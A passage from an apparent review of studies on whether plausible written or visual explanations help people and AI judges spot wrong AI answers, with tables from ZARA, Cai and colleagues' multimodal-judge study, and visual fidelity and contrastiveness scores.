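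Repeated use may change how doctors respond. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that a plausible explanation makes a doctor more likely to accept the answer it accompanies, but that a doctor who discovers a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may stop trusting the whole system. Kayser found that participants' trust in AI fell during the chest X-ray study, but 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and those errors alone could have caused the fall.

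Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest telling users how often explanations are misleading, and showing the second most likely answer with its own explanation. If a model is grading a brain tumour, the heatmaps for both grades might cover the tumour, and the doctor would see that they don't support one grade over the other.

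## Accepting or rejecting answers by their written reasons

A written reason makes claims that a reader can check, whereas a heatmap only marks a location, and a false claim may expose a wrong answer. But developers train language models to write coherent and helpful text, so a model can also write a sensible reason for a wrong answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that readers differ in how well they can judge a reason. Technical terms may convince a layperson to accept reasoning that a doctor may recognize as flawed. In the chest X-ray study, however, written explanations made even medically trained readers more likely to agree with wrong suggestions.

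### Plausible reasons from small models

In an early experiment, plausible reasons usually accompanied correct answers. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The model learned each of four tasks from only 48 examples with written reasons, then answered new questions and gave a reason for each answer.

Three students saw a sample of the questions, answers and reasons. They rated whether each reason could justify the answer on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes". A reason counted as plausible if its average rating was above the midpoint. The table shows how often the model's answers were right.

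| Task | Right, plausible reason | Right, implausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more nonsensical sentence | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Decide whether a post is offensive | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| Classify sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Answer common-sense questions | 77.2% | 47.6% |

The model was right 65.9% of the time across all its tests on common-sense questions. If the sample had the same accuracy, the students found the reasons plausible for about 72% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. The gap between these percentages is larger than for any of the visual explanations in *HIVE*. But rejecting every answer with implausible reasons would discard nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

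The students could also answer most of these questions themselves. Someone who already knows an answer is wrong will probably be harder to convince with a reason for it. Chen and colleagues had no group that judged the answers without reasons, and they did not compare plausibility with the model's confidence, so it is unclear how much the reasons added.

Some reasons fit more than one answer. One question was about where a man with a plane to catch might have lingered, and its only description of the place was "an object made for humans to relax in". The model chose "couch", with the written reason that a couch is such an object. The labelled answer was "bed", which the same reason would support equally well.

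### Training on plausible examples

Chen and colleagues replaced human ratings with models trained for textual entailment, the sentence-pair task in e-SNLI. If the language model picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence because "you can't drive a computer", the reason supports the choice by contradicting the sentence. Three entailment models estimated the probability of the required relationship, in this case contradiction, and the average of their estimates was the plausibility score.

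Human ratings generally rose with this score, and answers with high scores were right more often than randomly chosen ones. The researchers then added the high-scoring answers and reasons to the 48 training examples and trained the model again. The table shows accuracy before and after for three model sizes.

| Task | 200 million parameters | 770 million parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
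| Nonsensical sentences | 67.3% → 74.1% | 81.3% → 87.2% | 89.0% → 93.7% |
| Offensive posts | 67.5% → 72.9% | 71.1% → 74.7% | 71.7% → 76.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 75.0% → 78.0% | 84.8% → 86.0% | 87.4% → 89.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 41.4% → 39.5% | 57.2% → 57.6% | 65.9% → 70.0% |

On common-sense questions, only the largest model clearly improved, and the smallest got worse. Few examples passed the threshold there, about 13 for each of the smaller models and 48 for the largest.

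Some of the gains come from the entailment models' own ability to do the task rather than from the plausibility of the reasons. For sentence pairs, these models received both original sentences as well as the reason, so they were solving the same task as the language model, after training on one of the largest entailment datasets. If they agreed with an answer, it was probably right even if the reason was worthless. For nonsensical sentences, they received only the reason and the chosen sentence, so those gains are better evidence that the reasons were informative.

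### Reasons for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasons change people's opinion of an answer. The study used 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, each with the right answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o, a much more capable model than the one in *ZARA*, wrote a reason for and a reason against every answer. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The reason for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private, and the reason against it was that many people share one.

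People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without reasons came from an earlier study.

| Reason shown | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | Social, gap | General, right answer | General, wrong answer | General, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
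| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supporting reasons raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make it seem less certain. Differences between the two groups of raters could also have contributed, but are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because ratings of wrong answers rose with supporting reasons and fell with opposing ones.

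The researchers also collected ratings from 17 language models. Supporting reasons raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points and of right answers by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the gap between the two narrowed for the models too.

Right answers still had higher average ratings than wrong ones in every condition. *ZARA* also found that plausible reasons tended to accompany right answers. But raters distinguished right from wrong answers better when they saw no reasons. A link between plausible reasons and right answers is therefore not evidence that reading the reasons helps people judge the answers.

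### AI judges and plausible explanations

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers in testing and training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can process images and text. The judges saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The study varied the explanation for each answer but kept the image, question and answer the same. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 answers, 96 of which were wrong, and most of the explanations.

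| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain justifications reduced the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for right answers. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had no greater effect on average.

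Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept them:

*d*′ = *z*(*R*_wrong) − *z*(*R*_right)

*c* = ½ [*z*(*R*_wrong) + *z*(*R*_right)]

*R*_wrong and *R*_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d*′ means the judge discriminates better, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rejection rates in the table, plain justifications raise *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lower *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers also calculated both measures for each judge and found a clear average shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination.

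The effect of the explanations on the judges' overall accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. In the experiment, where more than half were wrong, accuracy fell by less than two points. If only 10% were wrong, the same change in rejection rates would raise accuracy from 73% to 82%, even though the judges would accept 70% of wrong answers instead of 58%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the explanations had improved the judging.

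Two controls tested whether any added text would make judges more likely to accept an answer. Generic text that resembled an explanation made them slightly stricter. Reasoning taken from another question made them much stricter, raising the share of right answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points. The shift towards acceptance therefore seems to depend on text that supports the particular answer.

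Persuasive arguments could sway judges even on questions they usually answered correctly. On 70 easy questions, judges gave the right answer 93.2% of the time, but these arguments lowered their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main test when they saw explanations. However, GPT-5.6 Luna showed the usual shift towards acceptance on separate questions about objects in photographs.

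On this separate set, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain justification. Adding a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rate to 50.3%. Like the heatmap on the flagpole in the earlier example, the box marks something that is in the picture but is not the right answer.

Compared with explanations alone, telling judges to decide conservatively raised the average rejection rate for wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effects varied widely. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 percentage points for one judge but lowered it by 1.0 for another.

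### Checking a reason against the image

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores for people who cannot see the image a model is asked about, such as blind users of an AI assistant. In the paper's example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph of a building with a clock shows. It answers "noon", citing the clock and the shadows, but the right answer is "afternoon". An existing program that rates whether statements fit common sense gives this explanation 0.88 out of 1.

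The first score, visual fidelity, tests the explanation's claims about the image. GPT-4o turns them into yes/no questions and then answers these by looking at the image:

visual fidelity = (questions answered "yes") / (all questions)

The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. After removing any mention of the possible answers from the explanation, an entailment model estimates how strongly the rest supports each one:

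contrastiveness = P(explanation supports chosen answer) / Σ P(explanation supports each answer)

The explanation for "noon" has a visual fidelity of 0.50, because the image does not confirm some of its claims. The explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, since it never gives the time on the clock. Its contrastiveness is about 0.98/(0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29.

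He and colleagues tested the scores on three vision-language models' answers to 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones.

| Score | Everyday photographs | Blind users' photographs | Exam questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
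| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Product of the last two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

The plausibility score was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The product also beat the best existing text-only score, which had an overall difference of 0.100. These differences depend on how widely each score varies, so they are harder to compare than AUROCs would be.

The weak result for blind users' photographs is partly due to the labels. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers that were marked wrong despite high visual fidelity, and found that 12 were valid. One identified "downtown Toronto" in a photograph labelled "tall buildings".

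The researchers compared the product with the model's own confidence for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model. On everyday photographs, the product separated right from wrong answers slightly better (0.320 against 0.252), but confidence was much better calibrated (ECE 0.046 against 0.164). On exam questions, the product did better on both measures. The comparison does not show how much the product would add for a user who already knows the model's confidence.

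In a user study, participants read the question, answer and explanation but could not see the image. For questions about everyday photographs, also showing participants the product score raised the accuracy of their judgments by 11.1 percentage points and reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude "unsure" responses. Every group saw the explanations, so the gain came from the score and does not show that the explanations helped.

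### Withholding answers with poor explanations

A system can also use a quality score to decide whether to show an answer. In *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a second classifier to predict how users would rate an explanation. If the predicted rating is too low, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. The explanations are feature attributions for tabular data, but the same question applies of whether an explanation's quality predicts correctness.

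Stradiotti and colleagues tested a model that estimates the chance that a football shot will become a goal, using five features such as the distance to the goal. Five football fans rated each of 1,050 explanations by how well it matched their own reasons for the estimate. They could also mark features that the model seemed to use wrongly. The researchers removed careless participants and explanations on which the raters strongly disagreed, leaving 718 explanations.

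The latest version of the method separated well-rated from poorly rated explanations with an AUROC of 0.64. The best competitor, a score designed to imitate human ratings, reached 0.53. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, so confident predictions did not have better-rated explanations.

These numbers measure how well the method predicts ratings. They do not show whether it finds wrong predictions, and the researchers recommend combining it with a method that does. The outcome of a single shot is weak evidence of whether a prediction was wrong, since a shot with a 10% chance of success sometimes goes in.

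In other tests, simulated users objected to explanations that gave weight to sex or race, and the method reached AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.99 on two datasets. The simulated ratings followed a fixed rule, so they were easier to predict than real opinions. Withholding predictions with such explanations might protect the people affected, but could also hide evidence of bias unless someone inspects the rejected cases.

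### Checkable reasons and capable writers

How much a written reason helps to identify a wrong answer depends partly on whether the judge can check the reason. The students in the *ZARA* experiment could compare a reason with the question and with what they knew about the world, but the common-sense score that He and colleagues tested had no access to the image. The score barely separated right from wrong answers even for LLaVA, the weakest of their three models, so a reason's plausibility does not necessarily indicate whether the answer is correct, even when a weak model wrote it.

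Access to the image does not prevent this either, since supportive text made most of Cai and colleagues' judges more lenient even though they used the images. Replacing the images with blank ones reduced discrimination in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation, which shows that the judges relied on them. To measure visual fidelity, the checking model uses the image to answer one factual question at a time. It is given neither the proposed answer nor the argument for it, so a persuasive argument cannot influence it directly.

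The ability of the model writing the explanation may matter too. On questions about everyday photographs, visual fidelity differed by 0.181 between LLaVA's right and wrong answers, compared with 0.080 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.085 for GPT-4o. A more capable model may describe an image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4o also checked its own explanations in this test, so it could have confirmed its own misreadings. Contrastiveness did not show the same pattern, with differences of 0.243 for LLaVA, 0.283 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.248 for GPT-4o.

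The contrast between *ZARA* and Palta and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation. A small model with 48 training examples may struggle to justify a wrong answer, while GPT-4o can argue for either side when asked. But the two studies also used different questions and instructions. Cai and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed which model wrote the explanations. Explanations by Gemini 3 Flash reduced how often judges rejected wrong answers by 12.4 percentage points, almost as much as those by GPT-5.4 mini. Both models are recent and lightweight, so a proper test would need weaker and stronger models to explain the same wrong answers to the same judges.
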